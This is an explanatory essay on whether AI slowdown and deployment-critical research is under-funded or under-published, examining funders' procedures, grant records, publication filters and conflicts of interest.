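# Whether AI research that questions deployment or proposes slowdowns is under-funded or under-published

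## The claim and the steps between an idea and a published paper

Charitable foundations, governments, universities and AI companies pay for most research on the risks of AI. The results appear in journals and at conferences, where other researchers judge a paper before it is published (peer review), or as preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review. Most of this work tries to make AI systems safer while development continues, for example through better tests for dangerous abilities or training methods that make a model harder to misuse. A smaller body of work asks whether developers should build or release certain systems at all, or whether the whole field should slow down. Some people in AI safety, AI ethics and AI policy say this second body of work is small because funders, employers and reviewers stop it more readily than other research, owing to its conclusions.

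That complaint combines four claims about two kinds of research. *Slowdown research* argues for, designs or assesses a pause, a limit or a deliberate slowing of AI development. *Research questioning deployment* produces results that would count against releasing an AI system, or releasing it on the planned terms. Either kind could get too little money, or too little of it could be published, and any one of these four claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a foundation may fund a slowdown report that no conference will accept, and a company may fund a critical study of its own chatbot but not publish the results.

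Campaigners are the loudest in claiming that this research is under-funded. PauseAI, a group that organises for a halt to the most advanced AI development, calls building a social movement "badly neglected" and asks donors to pay for it, though this concerns advocacy (work to persuade officials or the public) rather than research. Among academics, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the published evidence on AI leans towards benefits over harms because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and industry money and staff are present throughout the field. Some grantmakers and other safety researchers dispute the claim, saying they turn down proposals because the proposals are weak or because they think a pause is bad policy. Others say there is little demand, since few researchers choose the subject and few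 readers ask for it.

### What the two kinds of research look like

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of slowdown research. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China could lead a worldwide halt to work on AI that would surpass people at every mental task. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some 2025 models were already slightly above the upper limit (the authors put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24), so the ban would immediately rule out training runs of a size already in use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The authors, who work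 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will for it does not exist.

The example of research questioning deployment is a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control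 group did better, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The models are now a couple of generations old, but the paper's recommendation to test such systems with real users before offering them to the public does not depend on which models were tested.

The trial belongs in this category because its results count against releasing chatbots for medical use on the basis of exam scores, even though the paper does not say that chatbots should stay out of medicine.

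Other papers are hard to assign to one category. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by staff at the AI company Hugging Face, argues against systems that write and run their own code beyond set constraints, and favors designs that leave a person some control. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. It counts as slowdown research because it proposes a limit on development, but its argument is based on the risks of a type of product that companies were already selling. Anyone who counts papers has to decide how to classify such cases, and when the totals are small, that decision can change the result considerably.

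The two kinds also differ in where bias could enter. The subject of a slowdown proposal is usually clear from the first page of the grant application, so a funder who dislikes the idea can reject it at the start. The medical trial became research questioning deployment only when the data came in. If the chatbot users had done well, the same protocol would have supported release. A funder could have guessed at the outcome, but only people who handled the finished results, such as an employer or a journal editor, could have stopped the study because of them.

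Research on slowdowns does not have to favour them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study when rival countries would keep to a pause on the most advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves its rival less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can hold through month 18.9. A supporter of a pause can use that result to design an agreement, and an opponent can cite it as evidence that a pause would not last. A reviewer who finds the whole topic unserious would reject the paper whatever its result, while a reviewer who objects only to the conclusion "we should pause" might well accept it. These are separate biases, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other.

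### Too little compared with what?

"Under-funded" and "under-published" mean nothing without a baseline, and people who argue about them often have different ones in mind.

One baseline is merit, by which slowdown research is under-funded if more money for it would do more good than the same money does elsewhere. Grant data can't settle whether that is true, because the answer depends on whether AI development should slow down, which is itself in dispute. A reader who agrees with Scher and colleagues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable will find almost any present budget too small, while a reader who thinks a halt would be useless or harmful will find the same budget too large. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a judgement about merit when it describes what a pause would require as "underdeveloped", meaning that useful work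 remains undone. That judgement could be correct even if every funder and reviewer had been perfectly fair.

Equal treatment is a different standard, under which research that questions deployment or proposes slowdowns should get the same reception as work of the same quality that reaches the opposite conclusion. An accusation of bias needs this baseline. A researcher could in principle test for equal treatment directly by sending reviewers two versions of one study with opposite conclusions. But "the same quality" is hard to judge in practice, because reviewers who reject a paper for its conclusion will rarely say so, and will often sincerely believe that the methods were the problem.

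The easiest baseline to quantify is the share of experts who hold the view. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers in 2023 which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower" and another 30% chose "somewhat slower", against 27% for the current speed and 39% for something faster. If publications should mirror opinion, the expected share is therefore 5% or 35%, depending on whether a mild preference counts. The answers are also three years old. And it isn't obvious that publications should mirror opinion, since many researchers may want AI to go slower without having a question about it that they could study.

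The report that there are few papers is directly relevant only to the last of these baselines. Bias would produce a scarcity of papers, but so would a shortage of people who want to do the work.

Political scientists have a similar problem with null results, meaning findings of no statistically detectable effect. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles in more than 150 political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. A count of published articles can't show whether journals reject null results, as the title suggests, or researchers never submit them. Finding out requires following projects from the beginning.

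### Following a project from idea to print

Think of the path to publication as a row of filters, a filter being any step at which some projects stop and others go on. The number that come out at the end is then a product:

**published papers = projects conceived × share pursued × share funded × share released × share accepted**

*Projects conceived* is the supply, meaning the number of projects of a given kind that researchers want to do before any filter applies. *Share pursued* is the fraction they try to carry out after considering their careers, their supervisors and the odds of success. *Share funded* is the fraction of those that get funding. *Share released* is the fraction that get past employers who review staff papers before they can be submitted or posted, as AI companies do. *Share accepted* is the fraction of submitted papers that pass peer review. A filter is biased if it stops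 projects of equal quality at different rates because of their conclusions.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. Ordinary safety work starts with 1,000 ideas and slowdown work with 50.

| Step (all figures invented) | Ordinary safety work: pass rate | Projects left | Slowdown work: pass rate | Projects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceived | – | 1,000 | – | 50 |
| Pursued | 60% | 600 | 40% | 20 |
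| Funded | 40% | 240 | 30% | 6 |
| Released | 90% | 216 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Accepted | 25% | 54 | 20% | 1.1 |

Slowdown work ends up with about one paper, or 2% of the total, compared with 54 for ordinary safety work. If it had the same pass rates as ordinary safety work, its 50 ideas would have led to 2.7 papers, or about 5% of the total.

Slowdown projects pass the first filter two-thirds as often as other projects, get funded three-quarters as often, and pass peer review four-fifths as often, with no difference at release. None of these gaps looks alarming alone, but together they result in 60% fewer slowdown papers than equal pass rates would. Someone who examined only peer review would find a difference of five percentage points and might reasonably consider it unimportant.

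In this example, however, low supply explains most of the scarcity of slowdown papers, even though slowdown work has much lower pass rates. Equalising every pass rate would add 1.6 slowdown papers, while raising the number of ideas from 50 to 1,000 at the current pass rates would add more than 20. Evidence of a bias against slowdown work is therefore not enough to show that the bias is why there are so few papers. The lower pass rates might also have a cause other than bias, such as weaker proposals, which the table cannot rule out.

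Low supply also makes any bias hard to detect. In the example, only five or six slowdown papers reach a reviewer. Distinguishing a 20% acceptance rate from a 25% one would take roughly 1,100 submissions of each kind, using the conventional 5% significance threshold and 80% power.

The formula is simpler than the real process. Its factors influence one another. Researchers who expect a rejection may never begin, and then a bias in peer review, or even a rumour of one, appears in the figures as low supply. Supply can also change quickly. The reference list of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes three autumn 2026 preprints on how fast AI should go: Gan's paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A count from a year earlier would have missed all three. They count as published only if preprints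 do. In that case, the last filter no longer applies, and slowdown work in the invented example has 5.4 papers out of about 221.

### What real records look like, and who has them

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, measured most of the terms in the formula for social science survey experiments. They started from 794 proposals to a US programme that runs such experiments for academics free of charge. They surveyed the applicants, including those the programme had turned down, and got answers about 544 proposals. Of the 437 refused proposals in the sample, applicants carried on with 324 (74%), mostly by using cheaper data. Applicants' time for research predicted whether they persisted, but the size of their research budgets made no detectable difference. Much slowdown research also requires little beyond the researcher's time, so a refused grant need not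 end it, though a researcher who depends on the grant for a salary is in a much worse position than a professor with tenure.

Among the 107 projects that the programme did run, authors whose main hypothesis had held up wrote a paper 92% of the time, submitted every one of those papers, and had 82% of them accepted. Authors whose hypothesis had failed wrote a paper 72% of the time, submitted 79% of those papers, and had 81% of the submissions accepted. By these rates, 75% of the projects with a supported hypothesis led to an accepted paper, compared with 46% of those with a failed one. Almost all of that difference arose because authors did not write up or submit their null results. Moniz and colleagues think much of this was misjudgment, because authors expected editors to be more hostile to null results than the acceptance rates suggest.

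Habits like this can change. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), by Annie Franco and colleagues, studied 221 earlier experiments from the same programme and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published. In the later data the gap is about 30 points, and the published version of the newer study, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, confirms the decline. These percentages shouldn't be applied to AI research. A null result disappoints its author, whereas a slowdown paper may annoy the author's funder or employer, so papers could be lost at quite different steps. The method still applies, as does the warning that the step people blame may not be where papers are lost.

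The method needs records that hardly anyone outside the institutions can see. *Projects conceived* and *share pursued* leave no written record, so researchers have to ask people what they considered and dropped. *Share funded* requires the rejected applications, but funders normally announce only their grants. *Share released* requires a company's log of papers it delayed or blocked. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a count of what companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, leaves out unpublished research because outsiders can't see it, and its authors call the omission "potentially a significant limitation". *Share accepted* requires the rejected submissions, sorted by what they concluded. Scher's follow-up to the treaty draft, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on certain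 AI research. A workshop at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it, but an outsider can't tell how many similar papers the workshop declined.

Internal records can show that a plausible explanation of bias is wrong. An earlier analysis of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, found that Black applicants tended to propose topics with lower success rates, and raised the possibility that reviewers disliked those topics. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) tested this using 96,697 first-time applications, including the roughly 91% that were not funded, which the researchers could examine because they were NIH staff. Reviewers treated these topics about the same as others, taking 47% of the applications forward to full discussion,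 against 46% of the rest, and giving them nearly identical scores. The NIH still funded them less often, 8.2% against 8.8%, mainly because they went to institutes within the agency that funded a smaller share of the applications they received. That share ranged from 6% to 15% across institutes.

Something similar could happen to slowdown research if most proposals go to a few funders with small budgets and many applicants. The success rate would be low even if no reviewer objected to the conclusions. A critic could fairly reply that somebody decided how large those budgets should be. That is a complaint about priorities, and reviewers' scores are the wrong evidence for it.

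Without the files, outsiders have to ask the people involved. *Examining publication bias* describes two ways to look for a distorted record, which are following studies through the process and surveying the authors, reviewers and editors involved. In one survey that used a technique for sensitive questions, up to half of the psychologists who answered admitted to practising publication bias. But people can only report what they noticed and are willing to say, and a researcher whose grant application failed rarely learns whether the panel would have funded an equally good proposal that took the opposite view.

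## How AI safety philanthropies choose what to fund

A few foundations and donors provide most of the charitable money for work on catastrophic risks from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its staff look for promising grants and recommend them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes smaller grants, often to individuals, and Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic Ventures gave about $10 million in 2024, according to Granted AI, a company that lists grant opportunities. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, both campaigns and gives grants. It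 received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021.

| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $100 million a year | AI governance only (a critic's 2025 estimate) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | AI safety grants in 2023 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $10 million | all grants in 2024 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | AI safety grants in 2023 |
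| Future of Life Institute | about $400 million | endowment in late 2024, not yearly grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | publishes few of its grants |

These amounts cover different years and purposes, so adding them up would be misleading. They are also uncertain. Coefficient spent about $46 million on all AI safety work in 2023, according to a count of public grants, which is less than half of the later estimate for governance alone. Its giving has probably grown, but the two counts may also define the field differently. A rough 2025 estimate of AI safety spending from all sources is $400 million to $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million.

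### From expression of interest to decision

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, gives the most detailed public account of how an application proceeds. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a form meant to take no more than an hour. Coefficient aimed to answer within three weeks and in most cases gave no feedback. It asked successful applicants for a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours, and then aimed to decide within another three weeks whether to investigate the grant. During the investigation, a staff member worked with the applicant on the plan and the budget. Good Ventures or one of more than 20 other donors funded each approved grant.

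At the first stage, staff mostly considered whether the project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, whether the applicant had done similar work well, and whether the applicant showed good strategic judgment. A reviewer who believes a pause is naive could read a proposal to study one as a sign of poor judgment, and mark it down without noticing that they objected to its conclusion. This bias is only a possibility, and the judgment criterion could also help a slowdown proposal if the reviewer thinks development is going too fast.

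At LTFF, a lead fund manager scores each application from –5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold. The threshold used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5 and had risen to 2.9 when LTFF described the system. A higher threshold gives a single sceptic more influence. If two managers give a proposal 4 and a third gives it 0, the average is 2.67, which would have passed the earlier threshold but is below 2.9. Well-informed people disagree strongly about slowdown research, so this kind of split is easy to imagine.

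SFF relies on several people it calls recommenders, whose comments reach the applicant anonymously. Applicants can put one round of questions to them.

### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

Jason Green-Lowe published a long criticism of these procedures in 2025. He led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress to license the most advanced AI systems. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, then lost its funding and closed.

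Green-Lowe reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the people who choose AI safety grants at Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. Almost all had learned grantmaking inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money. He found six people with any experience at charities outside the movement, and none of the six appeared to have chosen grants there. He also counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on these teams, and estimated that US AI governance work as a whole had three researchers for every advocate. He thinks the two ratios are connected, because people who have spent their careers on research will find research proposals easier to appreciate.

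Green-Lowe also complains that the funders don't score applications against written criteria. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. There, independent judges gave points for specific things, such as up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised, and the organisers published the scores. The AI funders sent CAIP short emails instead. Coefficient praised its policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and said that it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups. Longview said it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for, and LTFF sent a standard refusal. Coefficient does publish six criteria, but Green-Lowe thought its email addressed three at most, and he couldn't tell how much any of them had counted.

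He had an obvious interest in the matter, and he sorted the staff into academics and advocates himself. He sent the funders a draft before publishing, and says that none of their corrections affected his main point. But in a later account of the closure, a former CAIP colleague who agrees with much of his criticism said that CAIP had hired too quickly, that some staff were in the wrong jobs, and that two members of the founding team left early. People familiar with the funders told this colleague that CAIP's own failings explained the refusals better than any general dislike of advocacy did.

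Green-Lowe complains that funders give too much to research and too little to advocacy. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that they underfund research on slowdowns. A team that drafts a treaty or models how a pause might collapse is doing research, so the preference he describes should help it.

Advocacy groups can also face a legal obstacle that research institutes run as ordinary charities don't. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation under US tax law, so it could lobby without the usual limits, but its donors got no tax deduction. Many foundations can't give to such groups, and Coefficient mentioned the less favourable tax treatment when it refused. The former colleague thought that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. Someone familiar with the funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which would be about $20 million a year. The tax rules are probably part of the reason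 the share is low.

The lack of written scores is more relevant to slowdown research, because it affects every applicant. With scores, a funder could compare proposals about slowdowns with the rest, much as the NIH researchers compared topics in medicine. Without them, a refused applicant can't prove bias and the funder can't easily disprove it. But scoring wouldn't necessarily make the result fairer. A funder that awarded points for political feasibility would penalise the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, however good the research was. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether feasibility is a fair criterion for research.

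### PauseAI US and the funders' ties to AI companies

PauseAI US is a closer case in one respect, because it openly asks for a halt. It organises protests and lobbies Congress for a treaty against building AI that surpasses people. It says it received nothing in SFF's main 2024 round, after smaller grants earlier. Like CAIP, it does advocacy, so SFF's decision not to fund it is also weak evidence about research. The decision doesn't suggest that SFF avoids political work either, since the fund has supported CAIP, the youth-led group Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The recommenders may have disliked protests or the idea of a pause, or simply preferred other applicants.

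Some people suspect a financial reason for refusals like these. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario is the company's chief executive. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board in return. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was then a researcher at OpenAI and that Karnofsky was engaged to his sister.

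The ties are real, but it is harder to show that they affect grants. Moskovitz is giving away most of his fortune, and even those who suspect an effect mostly don't accuse him of protecting his investments. They suspect that philanthropic founders who think well of an AI company will hire staff who agree, and that these staff will sincerely decide against funding the company's harshest critics. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient's AI governance grantmaking, has acknowledged that some groups would rather take money from funders without such connections.

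Ties to AI companies alone are unlikely to explain which funders refuse this kind of work. SFF has one of the closest ties, through Tallinn, who led the 2021 Anthropic round that Moskovitz joined, yet it made several grants to CAIP and has also supported PauseAI. FLI, which itself called for a pause, has rarely funded outside lobbying groups. This comparison covers only a handful of funders, and they aren't independent of one another (about 40% of LTFF's money in 2022 came from Coefficient), so it can't rule out that company ties have a modest effect.

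### Muehlhauser's reply and Habryka's rejoinder

Muehlhauser answered such complaints in late 2024, months before Green-Lowe published his. He wrote that Coefficient turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, and that people can't tell the reason from the refusal itself. Often the staff think a project is good but that another funder is better placed to support it. He said most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong.

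This is a fair warning about how to read anecdotes. If a funder refuses nine out of ten applications of every kind, then nine out of ten slowdown researchers will be refused, even though the funder treats them like everyone else. But if refusals carry no information about a funder's reasons, outsiders also can't use them to confirm that Coefficient's reasons were good.

He also denied that Coefficient protects AI companies. He thinks the leading companies are creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that people criticise them too rarely. He said Coefficient had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on important points, and that its grantees regularly promoted policies that nearly all frontier AI companies opposed.

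That makes a general bias in favour of the companies less plausible. It doesn't settle the question about slowdowns, because companies also oppose many much milder rules, such as stricter liability for harm. Muehlhauser added that most of Coefficient's money in this area had gone to training people and to basic knowledge, for example to the research group Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, rather than to work promoting particular interventions. A policy like that would exclude papers arguing for or against a pause, so it isn't biased under the equal-treatment baseline. Someone who thinks a pause is urgent could still call it a mistake.

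Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that Muehlhauser had described the wrong decision-maker. Coefficient advises donors, and Habryka estimated that one of them, Good Ventures, provided at least 95% of the money Coefficient influenced. Projects that Good Ventures doesn't want to support depend on other donors, who turn down most of what Coefficient sends them. Habryka thought publicly criticising Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances. He also expected Coefficient's estimates of a project's value to become less reliable where Good Ventures had strong views about its reputation, because an adviser can't keep disagreeing with its main client.

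Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team, and Habryka accepted that it might be substantially lower in AI governance. They came closest to agreement on right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some of it. He maintained that this made little difference because other donors had millions of dollars available but too few good proposals to fund. Habryka didn't believe him and thought Coefficient didn't know most of the people who could do such work.

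In one acknowledged case, a donor's preferences ruled out funding for a type of AI policy work that the advisers wanted funded. The same thing could happen to slowdown research, and the applicant would see only an ordinary refusal. But the exchange was about political affiliation and criticism of donors, so it shows how such a restriction could work without showing that one exists for slowdown research. The disagreement over whether money or good proposals are scarce also applies to slowdown research, and the two sides would need to look at the refused applications to resolve it.

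### The objections on merit

A funder may also decline to fund work on a pause because it thinks a pause would be harmful or pointless. The usual objection is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones, or China, will take the lead. Supporters answer that this is a reason for an international agreement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on verification because the United States and China don't trust each other.

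Another objection is that chips would accumulate during a pause, so developers could suddenly train much larger models when it ended, giving everyone else less time to adapt than steady progress would have. Supporters of a pause reply that it would also reduce demand for chips, and that an agreement could limit chips directly. Some opponents also argue that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. Supporters reply that much safety research doesn't require them, and that researchers are far from understanding the models that already exist.

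Perhaps the most interesting objection is that campaigning for a pause too early could make the outcome worse by losing the goodwill of AI company executives. On this view, how much effort AI companies put into safety during the period of fastest progress could matter more than any law. Executives might decide whether a tenth or a fifth of their AI systems' work goes to safety research, and they would choose the lower figure if they had come to see safety as their enemies' cause. The reply is that this assumes fairly gradual progress and executives who are open to persuasion, neither of which is certain.

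A pause would also delay whatever good AI can do. Congress seldom repeals laws, but lawmakers could give the rules an expiry date. The delay is a real drawback, and how much weight it deserves depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

These are reasonable grounds for not funding a protest, but much weaker grounds for not funding research, because researchers could study most of them. They could study whether rival countries would comply, how large a jump would follow a two-year pause, and what safety researchers should do with the time. The person who raised the point about goodwill still wanted people to lay the groundwork for a campaign later, when the danger is more obvious, and much of that groundwork would be slowdown research.

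A funder who doubts that a pause would work thus has some reason to pay someone to find out. Coefficient Giving allowed for this in its call, saying that researchers could argue that a policy proposal was unfeasible or unwise to implement. The funder's best counterargument is that if governments are very unlikely to agree to a pause, nobody will use most of the research on how to run one, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Funders can honestly make that judgment about the merit of the research.

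Supporters of a pause don't always want more research either. One donor who reviewed 28 charities in late 2024 concluded that government rules to slow AI were the most promising approach, and planned to divide $40,000 among two PauseAI groups and a project to test which public messages work. He ranked policy research below advocacy, partly because he didn't think laws to slow AI development would be hard to write. Green-Lowe likewise thinks the field has a dozen good ideas that nobody is promoting. Slowdown research may therefore be hard to fund, because funders who like research may be doubtful about a pause and the donors who are keenest on a pause would often rather pay for lobbyists.

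### Grants for slowdown research

Public grant records are better evidence than anecdotes, but they have serious limits. Foundations usually publish the recipient, the amount and a brief purpose, which for many of the largest grants is just "general support". If the recipient is an institute that works on ten subjects, it is hard to tell how much of the grant went to any one of them.

The clearest example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work. MIRI spent most of its existence on technical research, then turned in 2024 to arguing that governments should shut down frontier AI development. Its technical governance team does research to inform that policy. In 2021, MIRI received $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, so it didn't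 need to raise money for some years. These donations helped MIRI begin slowdown research, but they came well before the change of direction, so they aren't evidence that anyone had decided to fund that research.

SFF's support for MIRI is better evidence. In late 2025 SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised from other donors. MIRI had been calling for a halt for more than a year by then, so SFF knew its position. The money was for MIRI as a whole, including its efforts to persuade the public, so it is unclear how much paid for research.

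Coefficient has given more to research groups whose work might be useful in a slowdown. By late 2024 it had given just under $4 million to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies the control of computing power and agreements with China, among other things. The Centre for the Governance of AI had received about $6 million, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a much broader think tank at Georgetown University, about $105 million. A method for tracking chips would help a government enforce a pause, but it would be equally useful for export controls, and most of these groups' reports don't discuss a pause. Slowdown research therefore looks well funded if all of these groups' grants are counted, but very small if only MIRI's are.

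About 5% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted progress to be much slower. If spending followed opinion, and the guess of $800 million a year is roughly right, slowdown research would get about $40 million a year. MIRI's matching grant is a twenty-fifth of that, and it is hard to reach $40 million even with generous assumptions about unlabelled money. By this baseline, the research is probably under-funded.

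It is hard to tell from grant records whether funders treat slowdown proposals the same as other proposals, because the records don't show how many groups applied. A single grant to MIRI would be a good result for slowdown groups if only two had applied to SFF that year, and a bad one if 40 had. The foundations have the application numbers and could publish them by subject without naming applicants.

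### What funders asked for in 2026

Calls for proposals are useful evidence because funders write them before they know who will apply. As written, Coefficient's call was open to slowdown research. Coefficient sought work on international governance, including cooperation among the most important states, and on policies that companies could adopt or governments could impose, including "red lines" for scaling up models. A study of how to verify a pause would have fitted either topic.

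The other conditions would have been harder for a newcomer to meet. Coefficient preferred applicants who had a record of good research and worked at an established institution, and it typically started with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It also said that familiarity with its perspective on AI would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A professor who wanted $30,000 to write a position paper, whether for or against deploying a particular system, would have been a poor match. Since closing the call, Coefficient has had its staff spend more time finding gaps themselves, and it hasn't decided when it will invite open applications on AI governance again. It still expects to increase its spending on the subject this year. Researchers it already knows will have an advantage, and few of them have specialised in slowdowns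 so far.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call run with Macroscopic, comes closer to funding slowdown research than most calls do. It offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Applications close on 23 October 2026. Astralis suggests that these countries could act as neutral parties in verifying agreements, and one section of the call covers helping the great powers coordinate. Verification is the part of a slowdown that would need the most technical research, so a proposal on checking compliance with a training limit would suit the call. Verification research would also be useful for agreements that don't slow AI development, which may be why funders find it easier to support than a pause.

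The largest new commitment by a traditional foundation is less promising for research on slowdowns. In July the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for security and emerging technology, including defences for power grids and hospitals, and rules for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Its president, Amber Miller, described progress and safety as "natural complements, not competing approaches", and the foundation wants its work on global rules to advance American leadership. The programme does not formally exclude research on a slowdown. But the case for slowing down assumes that progress and safety compete, at least for now, so an applicant making that case would have to argue against the programme's premise.

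The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could soon be larger than all of these. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience without giving a deadline. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, up from about $7.6 million in 2024. The 2024 total included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on keeping very capable AI systems under control.

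The OpenAI Foundation has a plain conflict of interest. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Observer put at around $130 billion. If a slowdown reduced the value of those shares by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion, or 13 times its minimum budget for grants this year. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's programme on AI resilience. The foundation says this programme supports "practical technical solutions" for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. Read literally, that includes better safety tests and excludes treaties. But a slogan on a website is weak evidence of what the programme will fund, and the programme is too new for its grants to show how it treats research with unwelcome conclusions.

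Its fund for community groups is further along. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits exploring how AI can help the people they serve. Grantees can use any company's tools or none. The grants aren't a source of money for research, though. Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation's $50M People-First AI Fund* reports that think tanks and programmes attached to universities could not apply.

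Research questioning deployment faces a different funding gap. *Open Call for Proposals*, published in September 2026 by Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, offers $10 million for American communities that want a say in how AI affects education, work and the arts. One of the three approaches the group will fund is resisting AI systems that people feel were imposed on them. For example, a coalition of workers could get up to $1 million to fight surveillance by their employer. The call also covers audits and evaluations, but it excludes projects that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership or action. Coefficient, by contrast, welcomed research in its call, but only if the research had major relevance to global catastrophe.

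The trial in which chatbots failed to help people identify their illnesses would have fitted neither call. It was a pure research project, and the harm it studied was not a global catastrophe. Both funders could have rejected it without objecting to its results. Researchers who want to do such studies have to seek funding elsewhere, mainly from governments, universities and the AI companies themselves.

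## Government and company money for university research

Governments and charities pay for much more AI research than companies do, judging by the funding that papers acknowledge. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding statements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51% of the papers had public or non-profit money and 10% had company money. The rest named no funder. But acknowledgements miss much of what companies provide, such as computing time, data, consulting work and jobs. A company can affect a field's results through any of these without telling researchers what to write.

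### How a sponsor can influence results without dictating them

The simplest way for a sponsor to influence research is to choose its topic. Coca-Cola, for example, funds extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The studies may be sound, but they draw attention away from sugary drinks. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) suggests that technology companies have done something similar by funding research on how people use their products rather than on how the companies design them. The equivalent in AI would be to fund studies of how patients should phrase questions to a medical chatbot, but not studies of whether to offer it to them.

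A sponsor can also fund researchers whose methods already suit it, without interfering in their work, which is known as industrial selection. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten groups study whether a product does harm, and each publishes four papers a year. Five groups run short experiments, which find harm a quarter of the time. The other five follow users for years and find harm three-quarters of the time, so half of the 40 papers report harm. The company then gives the first five groups enough money to double their output. Now 25 of the 60 papers, or 42%, report harm, although the researchers are as honest as before and use the same methods. The share could keep falling as the better-funded groups train more students and win more of the senior jobs.

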